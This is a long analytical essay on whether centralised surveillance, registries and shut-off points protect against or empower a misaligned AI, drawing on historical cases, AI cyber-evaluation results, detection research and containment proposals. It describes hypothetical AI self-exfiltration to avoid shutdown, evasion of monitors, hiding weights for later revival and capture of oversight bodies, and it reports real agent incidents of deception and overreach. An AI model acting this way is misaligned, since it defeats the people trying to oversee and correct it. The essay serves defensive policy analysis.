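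Before the Second World War, the Netherlands had one of the most thorough population registers in Europe. For ordinary administration, each municipality kept a card on every resident that recorded their address, family details and religion. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers kept the civil service running, and in January 1941 they ordered everyone with a Jewish grandparent to register. About 160,000 people did. The Germans and their collaborators murdered roughly three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, compared with about a quarter of those in France.

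Historians disagree about how much the registers contributed to this difference. The SS also had a stronger hold on the occupation government in the Netherlands, and the country is flat and crowded, with few places to hide. But the registers certainly made people easier to find, even though the cards were kept in hundreds of municipal offices. Those offices all used the same format and answered to one national inspectorate, so storing the records in many places offered little protection once a hostile authority could give orders to all the offices.

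The resistance found the records hard to destroy. In March 1943 its members set fire to the Amsterdam registry, but only about 15 per cent of the cards burned, and the Germans executed twelve people for the attack. A central office in The Hague also held copies of identity card records, which the police could use to expose forgeries. British aircraft bombed that office in April 1944, killing about 60 people.

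Afghanistan's government lost its records much faster. In August 2021 the Taliban took over the state, including databases that the United States and its allies had helped to build. One of these, a payroll system for soldiers and police, held about half a million records, with details such as each recruit's relatives and the elders who had vouched for him. It was meant to stop commanders from collecting wages for soldiers who did not exist. The Taliban also seized American handheld devices that read fingerprints and irises. It is unclear how much they have used any of this, because they could also find former soldiers through informants and paper files.

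Control can also pass to others without a war. After winning Greece's 2019 election, Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis placed the National Intelligence Service under his own office. In 2022 he acknowledged that it had tapped an opposition leader's phone, and called the tap lawful but politically unacceptable. So even people who trust an interception system's present owner have to consider who might control it next.

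Transfer could benefit a misaligned AI if officials trusted it enough to let it run a surveillance system, or if a faction that relied on the AI took over the state and inherited the system. In either case, the AI would get the staff, the legal authority and the cooperation of banks and telephone companies, which a hacker would lack. This makes transfer potentially the most complete kind of capture, but it depends on political events that no security test can measure.

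### What AI changes about break-ins

The Greek intruders had to write thousands of lines of code in a specialized language few people knew. AI can now do much of this work. In September 2025 the AI developer Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, probably run by the Chinese state, in which AI agents did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about 30 targets. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real outside systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

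In a test published in December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute had three OpenAI models try to break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Constantin (2026) explains in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network took five months to design, build and secure and, unlike the institute's earlier test networks, had no deliberately weak route for models to find. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

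| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

Twelve successes in a row do not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra would always succeed, even on this network. A model with a 78 per cent chance of success in each run would succeed in all 12 about one time in 20. According to Constantin, the models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its test networks before. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first model to complete its attack simulation on a small, weakly defended company network.

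Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching Zero Energy or responding to the attack, so the result does not show whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access. This matters for surveillance systems, since the Greek intruders needed to stay hidden for seven months. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test by an outside security company, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 51 per cent of evasion challenges and GPT-6 Astra in 52 per cent, while success at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85 to 100 per cent. AI seems to be improving faster at breaking in than at hiding, although an AI that needed only an afternoon's access to an identity provider might not have to hide for long.

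A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no passwords, but they effectively started with a foothold in the network. Zero Energy is therefore a better test of what an AI could do once inside a network than of how it would get in. This limitation may matter little for a police database that hundreds of officers and several suppliers can reach, because one careless user could provide the foothold, and an AI deployed by the database's owner would already have one.

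The institute also turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what the public versions would do. This difference is important for a human criminal using a public model, but less so for a misaligned AI, because training a model to refuse harmful requests may not stop it from doing harm that nobody requested. Filters and monitors outside the model could still stop it while it was running on its developer's computers, but not if it had copied itself elsewhere.

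Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there was less to explore but also fewer ways in. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. But the AI Security Institute considers its results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that threshold by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. Both findings can be right if Irregular's hardest targets were better defended than Zero Energy. Together, they suggest that an ordinary, carefully built network is no longer safe from the best models when nobody is watching it, though the very best defences may still hold.

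### How far the precedents carry

The known break-ins prove that surveillance systems can be captured, but a buyer can't use them to estimate how likely that is for another system. People hear about an intrusion only if somebody discovers it and makes it public, so the most successful ones may be missing from the record. The Greek taps came to light only because text messages went astray. On the other hand, failed attempts get little coverage. Ericsson checked its equipment in other countries and did not find the rogue software anywhere else.

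The intruders also had advantages that an escaped AI might lack. States can pay staff for years, recruit insiders, and protect their hackers from arrest. If Iran discovers an Israeli server that receives its camera footage, it can't order Israel to switch the server off. An escaped AI would have to run on computers in somebody's territory, and the owners could cut the power once they found it. But it could work around the clock, copy its skills to as many machines as it could obtain, and attack many systems at once.

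AI helps defenders too. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November 2026 that it was enabling people to find and fix flaws faster than ever. He said the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received more than a thousand fixes in a month. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Horne still expected many more incidents, because attackers could now discover and use old flaws on a huge scale.

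Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, thinks that attackers benefit more from AI than defenders do for now. He argues, as Martin reported in September, that an attacking AI gets a clear signal when an exploit works, and nothing terrible happens to the attacker when it doesn't. A defensive AI may not know whether it has succeeded, and its mistakes can take down the system it is protecting, so a human has to approve each important step. Chismon's point applies more strongly to interception equipment and identity providers, whose owners can rarely tolerate an interruption, than to a town's cameras, which can be offline for an hour while a technician repairs them.

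Finding flaws faster helps only those who install the fixes. A large supplier can patch all its cameras overnight, and it may be able to pay for the best AI tools to search its code first. A town with one part-time technician may take months to patch its own. Centralized systems therefore have an advantage in fixing flaws, despite the danger of a captured update channel.

### Small systems are not safe either

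Marrapese discovered in 2019 that he could easily hack millions of cameras from his home office. In 2026 he scanned the internet for unprotected camera feeds and got nearly three million hits, in almost every country, including almost 2,000 in Iran. These cameras belong to shops, households and other owners who often never set a password or installed a security update. SecurityWeek, citing Israeli media, reports that Hamas hacked cameras in southern Israel before its attack of 7 October 2023. It also reports that Russia hacked cameras in Kyiv in 2024. Iranian hackers have targeted cameras in Israel and the Gulf states since the war with Iran began.

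Dispersing cameras can increase the average number an attacker captures while making it much less likely that the attacker captures a large share of them in the same year. In the earlier example, 200 towns have 50 cameras each. Suppose a well-run central system would have a 2 per cent chance of being captured in a year, while each town, with fewer staff, would have a 20 per cent chance of losing its own cameras. On average, the attacker would get 200 of the 10,000 cameras from the central system and 2,000 from the towns. But the central system would have a 2 per cent chance of losing all 10,000, while the chance of 100 or more towns losing theirs in the same year would be practically zero if each town's risk were independent of the others'.

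Which design is safer therefore depends on how much of the country the AI would need to watch. An AI that had to follow one engineer in one town would have a 20 per cent chance of getting the cameras it needed under the dispersed design and a 2 per cent chance under the central one. An AI that had to watch the whole country would be more likely to succeed under the central design. Loss of control could involve either task, but watching the whole country would do more to make it permanent.

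Keeping each town's system separate also offers less protection against an AI than against people. If a human team needed a week to break into each town's network, it would need almost four years to break into all 200. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 200 attacks on networks as difficult as Zero Energy would cost $33,600, and an AI with enough computers could run them all on the same day. Small towns have been protected partly because attacking them was not worth anyone's time. A shared flaw or factory password would reduce the work further. An attacker would still have to succeed many times, but this protects people only if each network is reasonably secure.

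### Estimating the chance of capture

A buyer can begin by asking different questions about each route.

| Route | What the AI would need | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | A flaw or stolen login, and enough time before anyone reacts | Who can reach the system from outside? How quickly do technicians install repairs? When hired testers last broke in, did the staff notice? |
| Granted access | A job inside the system | Which AI tools can change records or settings, and how many at a time? Who has checked their permissions recently? |
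| Transfer of control | An owner who trusts it, or a successor who does | Who could order a handover? What would the new owner be able to do on the first day? |

The answers can then go into a rough estimate. If *b*, *g* and *t* are the chances that an AI which wanted the system would succeed by break-in, granted access and transfer, and the three are independent, the chance that at least one works is:

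P(capture) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − g)(1 − t)

With invented values of 30, 20 and 5 per cent, the chance of capture is about 47 per cent. Spending heavily on security might reduce the chance of a break-in to 10 per cent, but the chance of capture would still be about 32 per cent. Even a system that nobody could break into would have a 24 per cent chance of capture, mostly because of the AI already working inside it. Taking away that AI's ability to change records might therefore reduce the risk more than another round of security testing, and could cost less.

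The routes are not fully independent. A deployed agent might find passwords that help it break into the rest of the network, and officials who give an AI wide permissions may also be the most willing to let it take over. The estimate should also refer to a particular kind of AI and a particular period. A model released in July 2026 failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but the two newer models succeeded in every attempt they completed, so a figure for break-ins from the start of the year would already be out of date. A registry may stay in use for decades, so its owner has to plan for attackers much better than any that exist when it opens.

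## Counting what monitoring adds to safety

A central surveillance system might be worth the risk of capture if it prevented enough harm. To judge that, a buyer has to know what each kind of monitoring detects, how early, and whether it needs data on the general population.

| Kind of monitoring | What it detects | How early | Data on the general population? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reports of AI misbehaviour | AI that deceives or disobeys its users | Soon after a user posts about it | Public posts only |
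| Traffic to companies that run frontier models | An agent using a rented model | Possibly while it is active | Yes, because ordinary customers use the same services |
| Inspectors and hotlines at AI companies | Dangerous abilities or behaviour | Possibly before release | No |
| Chip registries | Large secret training projects | Possibly before training starts | No |
| Sequencing of wastewater or air | Known, altered or fast-growing pathogens | Sometimes before doctors report cases | No names, if samples cover many people |
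| Bulk telephone records | Contacts of known suspects | Usually after suspicion has arisen | Yes, on nearly everyone |
| Targeted foreign collection | Plans and contacts of chosen targets | Sometimes before an attack | Targets and the people they talk to |
| Street cameras | Crimes and people in view | During or after the event | Yes, on everyone who passes |

Early detection is useful only if it improves the chance of stopping the danger:

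benefit = chance of early detection × (chance of regaining control if warned early − chance if not)

If a monitor has a 40 per cent chance of giving an early warning, and a warning raises the chance of regaining control from 50 to 80 per cent, the monitor adds 12 percentage points to the chance of regaining control (40 per cent of 30). These figures are invented, but the same calculation explains why a system that collects a lot of data may add very little safety, because it rarely detects the right thing or detects it too late for anyone to act.

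### Detecting AI outside human control

Investigators routinely track hackers and weapons programmes through public information, a practice known as open-source intelligence. Bollinger and colleagues asked whether the same methods could find an AI operating outside human control. They consider both institutional compromise, in which an organization itself deploys the AI, and a "power-seeking agent" that escapes its developer and gathers resources.

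In their scenario for the second case, an agent inside an AI company works out that an upcoming evaluation may get it modified or shut down. Over several weeks it obtains more computing power through legitimate-looking requests. It uses stolen credentials to copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to outside computers. By the time researchers try to isolate it, several copies are running elsewhere, and it pays for more computing power with rewards it earns by finding software bugs.

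An escaped agent like this has to rent or steal computers, which leaves records outside the company, but an agent that a defence ministry has put in charge of its supplies already has everything it needs. An outsider might notice only that the ministry was buying from fewer and fewer suppliers.

Bollinger and colleagues list 12 observable traces and rate each for feasibility and value. Only two rate high on both. One is a conversation, published by the user, in which an AI lies to or disobeys them. The other is effort far beyond what the task requires. For example, a human hacker might disguise one function in a program because that is enough, while an AI might disguise the entire program, which normally only a state would do. The experts they interviewed were less confident in round-the-clock activity as a sign, since an AI could limit its activity to working hours.

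A third trace depends on the small number of cloud companies that run frontier models. One interviewee said such a model needs at least eight to sixteen specialized chips, and some designs need 72 or more. An agent can keep its files and tools on a laptop, but if it relies on a frontier model, it sends a request to one of these companies for each step of its reasoning. The interviewee called monitoring that traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

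Those companies can watch the traffic much more easily than outsiders can. A cloud company knows which account is sending requests, and an internet provider can see where they go, but an independent researcher usually sees neither. Bollinger and colleagues accept that most of the useful data are private, and one of their interviewees thought companies were very unlikely to share them unless regulation required it.

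Even a company with all the data would have trouble picking out a rogue agent. Software that catches a rogue agent 99 per cent of the time but wrongly flags one legitimate account in a thousand would raise about 1,000 false alarms when searching a million accounts for a single rogue agent. A security engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that years of attempts to flag unusual behaviour automatically had "never really succeeded". Lists of known attack patterns had worked better, the engineer said, but no such list exists yet for escaped AI.

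Watching the cloud companies would miss agents that run entirely on their own hardware, and some of those are worth catching. One interviewee, a software engineer, dismissed models that run on cheap consumer machines as "really not that smart", but a computer worm can do a lot of damage without the best model. In June 2026, the month the paper came out, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that freely available local models could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads (Matias and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*).

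The findings rest on 14 anonymous interviews. The chapter on infrastructure draws on four of them and the chapter on behaviour on three, so the agreement of "all three experts" about disproportionate work is weak evidence. The methods could not be tested on a real case, because there was no confirmed case of an AI escaping control by the time the twelve-week project ended. Bollinger and colleagues call their framework exploratory and say that open sources alone cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

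Real cases followed within weeks. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reviewed incidents reported by OpenAI and Hugging Face, by Anthropic, and by the UK's AI Security Institute, and placed them at Level 2 on its own warning scale. The think tank's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines Level 1 as warning signs seen only in research or controlled tests, while Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use.

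Matias and Zhang report that after the OpenAI incident became public, other developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. This suggests that some of the evidence was already in the developers' own records. Searching those records regularly would require no new data on the public and may be one of the easiest improvements to make. Ritika Verma of the Institute for Security and Technology argues that labs have moved quickly to contain their agents, but the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the agents can do (Verma, *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, 2026).

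The records seem reliable so far. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue compiled for a report on frontier AI risk, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against a user's intention. In 25 of them the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. In none did it take effective steps to disable a monitor or erase the evidence. However, an agent that succeeded in doing so would probably not appear in the catalogue, so the absence of such cases provides only limited reassurance.

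### Reports from users and employees

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs an observatory that collects published conversations with AI systems. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes its first results. The researchers used software to search X for posts about AI misbehaviour that included a screenshot of the conversation or a link to it. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. The software scored each report out of nine for evidence of scheming or related behaviour, such as ignoring a direct instruction. It also merged duplicates, and the remaining reports that scored five or more counted as incidents.

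More than 183,000 conversations posted between October 2025 and March 2026 yielded 698 incidents, or roughly one in 260. None was catastrophic. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest does not explain the whole increase. Growing use of AI agents might explain much of the rest, because more agents would produce more incidents even if each one behaved as well as before. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the observatory logged over 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the number in June.

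Speed is the observatory's main advantage. Older incident databases rely heavily on news stories and can take weeks or months to add an entry. The EU's AI Act gives companies between two and 15 days to report a serious incident. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think an emergency response may need information within hours or minutes, which automated collection could provide. But the method can catch only what a user notices, understands and decides to post. It is best at finding clumsy deception and would miss an AI that deceived its users successfully.

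It also shows that this sort of monitoring needs little personal information. The posts are already public, the software removes names and user IDs before anyone reviews them, and the language models that score them do not keep the text for training.

Employees of AI companies may notice problems before users do. In 2024, *AI Emergency Preparedness*, by Wasil, Smith and colleagues, described a hypothetical AI company whose systems had begun to speed up their own development. A few worried employees could have warned the government, but they did not know whom to call or whether anyone would take them seriously. The paper recommended regular government interviews with staff, a hotline answered by people who understand AI, and resident inspectors like those at nuclear power plants. An inspector with access to a company's internal tests could learn of a dangerous ability months before the public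 encountered it, without looking at citizens' records.

Companies have begun to report more on their own. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six more incidents (Wheatley, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, 2026). Voluntary reports are useful, but they leave a gap that an inspector would fill, because the company still chooses what to look for and what to publish.

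### Registries for AI chips

A chip registry records who holds the specialized chips that train and run large AI models. Factories report the chips they make, buyers register when they receive them, and the registry is updated whenever the chips change hands. An inspector can then visit a data centre and compare the chips there with the registry. If 10,000 are missing, somebody may be building a secret data centre. Reporting rules can add information about how the chips are used, for example by requiring developers and cloud companies to declare any training project above a certain size.

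Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* why chips are easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy data or algorithms, but a chip is a physical object that only one party can hold at a time. A chip's computing power is measurable, a few companies dominate key steps in chip manufacturing, and large training projects need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity.

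A registry is good at revealing a large training project that somebody wants to hide, but much worse at finding an escaped AI that only needs computers to run on. Bollinger and colleagues' interviewee estimated that 16 chips might be enough to run one copy of a frontier model, whereas a training project might use 100,000. A registry also would not have caught the OpenAI agents, because they started on computers whose owner was well known. It helps mainly by making other rules enforceable, such as an agreement between two countries to limit training.

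Plan A, a proposal for such an agreement between the United States and China, grew out of AI 2027. When it appeared in 2026, critics called its chip rules Orwellian and a "global panopticon". Scott Alexander, who had helped write AI 2027, defended them in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Plan A would require chip factories, their customers and data centres to register and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would also have to publish basic facts about their training and prove that they were running the code they claimed to run.

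Alexander compares this with the American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspections, which annoys doctors and patients but has not produced a dictatorship. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance. The comparison is less reassuring than he intends in one respect, because pharmacies also record each patient's purchase in a database that every doctor in the state can search. Plan A's registry would have no equivalent if it left out consumer devices.

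He argues that it could. An H100, a powerful AI chip, costs about $40,000, so no ordinary laptop contains one. Joining many weak chips works badly because they have too little memory and spend too much time waiting for data from one another. The largest successful training project spread over separate locations reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and even that used proper AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer hardware would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world. Alexander thinks even the Chinese government could not use that many in secret.

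The estimate leaves a large but limited margin for error. If better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a given model by a factor of ten, training it would take 0.5 to 1 per cent of the world's devices, which is still a very large number to hide. A further tenfold cut would be more worrying. The number of devices could also grow. If production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice its present level, Plan A would consider tradable limits on production or a redesign of consumer chips so that they could not train AI. Neither would require anyone to inspect a private laptop, but both show how a rule for data centres could spread to consumer products.

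Concentration of power is a better objection to chip rules than loss of privacy. A government that decides who may own AI chips can favour its friends and deny computing power to its critics, even if it knows nothing about citizens' private lives. Sastry and colleagues list centralization of power among the risks, along with threats to privacy and leaks of commercial secrets. They recommend exempting small-scale computing and computing unrelated to AI, regularly reviewing which chips the rules cover, and giving those affected procedural safeguards.

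Alexander concedes part of this. Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and would instead make companies publish their algorithms so that many others could catch up. He admits that a less idealistic government could pass the ban and leave out the publishing requirement. The plan would also eventually let either government halt the chips remotely, an emergency shutdown power that goes well beyond keeping a list.

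He also points out that the United States adopted stricter chip checks in January 2026 with hardly any protest. Chipmakers had to verify the identities of their customers and their customers' customers, and certify how well those customers guarded the chips. This shows that such rules can exist without immediately leading to tyranny, though a few months is a short test. The worry about a later government inheriting the registry remains.

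Monitoring machines can most easily turn into monitoring people at the companies that run chatbots. Months before someone killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI had banned the killer's account over posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police, and the company decided against it. Alexander uses the case to show that companies already monitor conversations. Plan A, by contrast, would have consumer AI services keep no user data. A developer that searched its customers' conversations for signs of a rogue agent would therefore be carrying out population surveillance, while an inspector who counted chips would not.

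### Finding a pathogen without identifying anyone

A misaligned AI might attack people with an engineered disease, as in the darker ending of AI 2027, where biological weapons spread quietly before they kill. Hospitals would be slow to notice an infection that caused no symptoms at first, but sequencing wastewater could find it even if no one felt ill.

People infected with a virus shed its genetic material into the sewers. A laboratory takes a sample at a treatment plant, extracts the DNA and RNA, and reads hundreds of millions of short fragments. Software discards fragments from humans and common bacteria, then compares the rest with known viruses. It can also look for a fragment that begins like a known virus and continues like something else, which may be a sign of genetic engineering. Even an unknown sequence may be detectable if its share of the fragments keeps doubling from week to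 week.

A Texas programme that began sequencing wastewater in 2022 found measles in a sample taken in Houston on 7 January 2025. Ten days later, the authorities reported two cases in travellers who lived in the area served by the same treatment plant, which has more than 200,000 other residents. The programme had found no measles in more than 800 earlier samples. The warning came later than the sample date because processing takes time, and the laboratory knew to look for measles.

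Finding something unfamiliar is harder, but some evidence suggests it can work. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project of the biosecurity organization SecureBio, looks for genetic fragments that join part of a known virus to an unexpected sequence. In 2024 it reported that its software had flagged altered pieces of HIV in wastewater. They probably came from harmless versions of the virus that laboratories and doctors use to carry genes into cells. The software detected these engineered sequences without a description of what to look for.

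How early such a system gives warning depends largely on how much it sequences. If the number of infected people doubles every five days, and the virus's share of the fragments rises at the same rate, reading ten times as many fragments detects the virus about 17 days earlier. A city could therefore get earlier warning by spending more on sequencing, without learning anything more about its residents.

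Testing volunteers at the border can provide an earlier warning. In the winter of 2021–22, an American programme that pooled nasal swabs from arriving air passengers detected one version of the Omicron coronavirus variant seven days before anyone else in the country reported it, and another 43 days before. Filters can also collect material from the air in airports and hospitals, although air usually holds much less of it than sewage.

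The authorities cannot identify who is ill from a wastewater sample covering 200,000 people, but a sample from a single apartment block might narrow it down to a few families. Wastewater also contains human DNA. Protecting privacy therefore depends on sampling large areas and deleting the human DNA fragments. An AI that took control of the analysis software could still hide a pathogen, but it would not gain a list of people to follow, so losing control of wastewater monitoring would be much less dangerous than losing control of a camera network.

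### What population surveillance has achieved

The best evidence on mass collection of communications comes from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US government agency whose members could see classified files. In January 2014 the board reported on the National Security Agency's collection of nearly all Americans' telephone records, which showed who called whom and when, but not what they said. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

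In seven years, the programme had arguably helped identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, the man behind the $8,500 donation to al-Shabab. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. The records sometimes supplied further contacts of existing suspects, but this mostly duplicated what the FBI could get itself. They also helped show that some foreign plots had no American connection.

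Two of the board's five members disagreed with its recommendation to end the programme. They thought that counting foiled plots was too narrow a test, because ruling out a threat quickly can also be valuable. The argument has some force for rare catastrophes, since a warning system may be useful even if it has never detected one. But a narrower successor programme did little better. In 2020 the board reported that the successor had cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports, only two of which gave the FBI information it didn't already have.

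In July 2014 the same board judged another programme much more favourably. This programme collects the communications of chosen foreigners abroad under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Analysts have to pick each target individually, and there were about 89,000 targets in 2013. The board reviewed about 30 cases in which the programme had first alerted the government to unknown terrorists or plots, and found that the programme contributed to more than a quarter of the agency's reports on international terrorism.

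Section 702 still intrudes on bystanders. It collects messages between targets and Americans, and the government could not tell the board how many. The two reports are also not a controlled comparison, because the programmes differed in what they collected as well as in whom they watched, and the contents of a suspect's e-mail are naturally more revealing than a list of telephone numbers. But the reports do not support the idea that a government must collect everybody's records to find dangerous people.

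Researchers have measured the effect of cameras by comparing places that had them with similar places that didn't. A 2019 review by the criminologist Eric Piza and colleagues combined 76 such evaluations and found that crime fell by about 13 per cent where cameras went up, relative to the comparison areas. The effect was largest in car parks and not significant for violent crime. Cameras worked better when somebody watched them live. The economist Mikael Priks found that after the Stockholm subway installed cameras, crime fell by about a quarter at city-centre stations, though some of it moved to the surrounding area.

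The effect of cameras on crime seems to depend heavily on how people use them. In a randomized trial in Newark, New Jersey, Piza and colleagues added an extra operator to watch selected cameras and two patrol cars that responded only to what the operator saw. Violence and disorder fell significantly compared with areas where the cameras ran as usual. In an earlier trial in Alexandria and Fairfax County, Virginia, police patrolled half of 30 high-crime spots with license plate readers, with no discernible effect on crime. That trial used only a few mobile readers, so the result may not apply to the dense networks of fixed cameras that came later.

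Cameras can also help solve crimes they do not prevent, as the search for the Brown University suspect showed. The criminologist Matthew Ashby examined about 250,000 crimes on British railways between 2011 and 2015 and found that investigators judged footage useful in 29 per cent of them. Railway stations have more cameras than most streets, so footage should be useful less often in a town.

Hardly any of this evidence bears on AI. The studies were about terrorists, thieves and pickpockets, and none tested whether surveillance could detect an AI or help people regain control of one. Street cameras would not record an AI copying itself between data centres. Population surveillance could help find people working for the AI, such as a technician who installs stolen chips, but investigators who suspected him could seek an order for his records and watch him specifically. A town may reasonably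 keep its cameras because they reduce car theft, but it should not count AI safety as a further benefit unless someone can explain what the cameras would detect and who would respond.

### When the monitor is the target

A body that monitors AI systems would be worth capturing. Bollinger and colleagues want an international one, with contributions from governments, universities and independent researchers, and they concede that it would be a target for human spies and for any AI that saw it as a threat. An AI that read the body's files could learn which behaviour had raised suspicion and avoid it. If it could alter the files, it could make its own activity look normal or send investigators after an innocent company. From a captured chip registry, it would also learn where to find the computers it needed.

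Published descriptions of how to spot a rogue agent help defenders, but an AI can also read them without any break-in. Bollinger and colleagues publish their general framework but would share the detailed signs only with trusted practitioners. This makes evasion harder but excludes some of the outside researchers whose participation they want. One of their interviewees expected an agent inside an organization to begin by mapping the security tools around it, so secrecy may not last long where the agent already has access.

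The earlier formula can include the danger of capture. Suppose that people would have a 50 per cent chance of regaining control without a monitor, and that a captured monitor would mislead them and cut that chance to 30 per cent. A monitor that adds 12 percentage points to the chance when it works, but has a 10 per cent risk of capture, still raises the overall chance to about 59 per cent. A bulk telephone database with the same risk of capture, but only a 1 per cent chance of providing an early warning, would lower the overall chance to about 48 per cent, so people would be slightly better off without it.

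The figures are made up. A telephone database would probably do more harm in the wrong hands than a list of chips, because it would also show who was calling whom to organize a shutdown. Better protection for the data would reduce the risk in both cases, but the telephone database in this example would add to safety only if the chance of capture were below about 1.5 per cent.

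## Counting what central shut-off points add

Centralization helps most with stopping a rogue AI once people have noticed it. If the AI runs in a few data centres, the operators can shut it down within hours if they agree to cut the power or the network. If it ran at a hundred sites, even defenders with an independent 95 per cent chance of cutting off each one would have less than a 1 per cent chance of cutting off all of them.

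### What an AI needs to keep running

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI would need in order to operate worldwide outside human control: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories, and the power supply. They are listed roughly in order of how much harm shutting them down would cause. An AI could survive in one place with fewer of them.

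Street cameras and population registries are not on the list. Centralizing them may help an AI that captures them, but it gives defenders no way to cut the AI off. Identity providers are a partial exception, because an operator can use one to revoke an agent's credentials everywhere at once.

Gruetzemacher divides containment into three classes by how much people have to shut down.

| Class | What people shut down | Examples |
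|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single facility | A developer isolates one data centre |
| 1 | Parts of the critical infrastructure | Authorities shut down cloud regions, split up networks or recall robots |
| 2 | Critical infrastructure over wide areas | Operators cut off electricity and stop factories |

Gruetzemacher considers a class of containment justified when the incident threatens about as much damage as the containment would cause. Class 2 could disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher reserves it for when humanity is about to be permanently disempowered.

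The step from Class 0 to Class 1 is likely to be abrupt, because an AI that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread to many. Shut-off points are therefore most valuable in what Gruetzemacher calls the self-exfiltration window, when a capable AI has just become independent but has no backup copies or computers of its own. After that, using a shut-off point may stop only one copy of the AI.

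### Circuit breakers and escalation

The right shutdown method also depends on whether the AI is resisting. In an accidental loss of control, many AI systems might compete for electricity or money faster than anyone could follow, without any of them trying to escape. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for such cases. They trip automatically at a preset limit, and people can reset them quickly once they find the fault. Similar mechanisms already halt stock trading after a steep fall and shut down nuclear reactors when a reading passes its safety limit.

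An AI that deliberately resists would adapt to a fixed limit, so for this case Gruetzemacher recommends escalation, a method borrowed from the escalation ladders of nuclear strategy. Officials authorize increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Escalation is slower than a circuit breaker and needs more political preparation, but an automatic switch for a whole country's electricity would be too dangerous. If each of 100 breakers tripped by mistake once in ten years, there would be ten false shutdowns a year, which might be tolerable for single data centres but not for power grids.

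The framework does not explain how to detect an incident or verify what kind it is. This is a serious gap, because people who mistook an AI's resistance for an accident might reset the breaker and release the AI.

Gruetzemacher says a compromised circuit breaker should default to disconnection. A relay could, for example, keep a data centre online only while it receives a fresh, signed signal every minute. If an AI jammed the signal or wrecked the controller, the data centre would go offline. To stay connected, the AI would have to forge the signal, which is much harder than sabotage. Gruetzemacher proposes a similar arrangement for robots, whose hardware would stop working without regular authorization from a human-controlled system.

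Containment does not get rid of the AI. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, an AI splits its weights into pieces and hides them on many people's phones and computers. A small program monitors the news and reassembles the AI when it detects reports that the authorities are reconnecting networks. The revived AI might run very slowly, but it would have information about how the first attempt had failed. People therefore have to remove the threat before they lift the restrictions, and replacing the affected computers and network equipment may be the only way to be nearly certain that it is gone. For power systems, Gruetzemacher would require in-person authentication by two people before a restart.

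### Pulling the plug on a data centre

In *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026), Scribner reported President Trump's assurance that we "always have something to stop them". A month later, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues concluded in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026) that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an escaped AI's electricity fast enough.

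They describe six steps for stopping an AI, and each can fail:

1. The developer or deployer monitors the AI, but it hides what it is doing.
2. They revoke its credentials, but it has others that nobody knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model, but copies are running on other people's computers.
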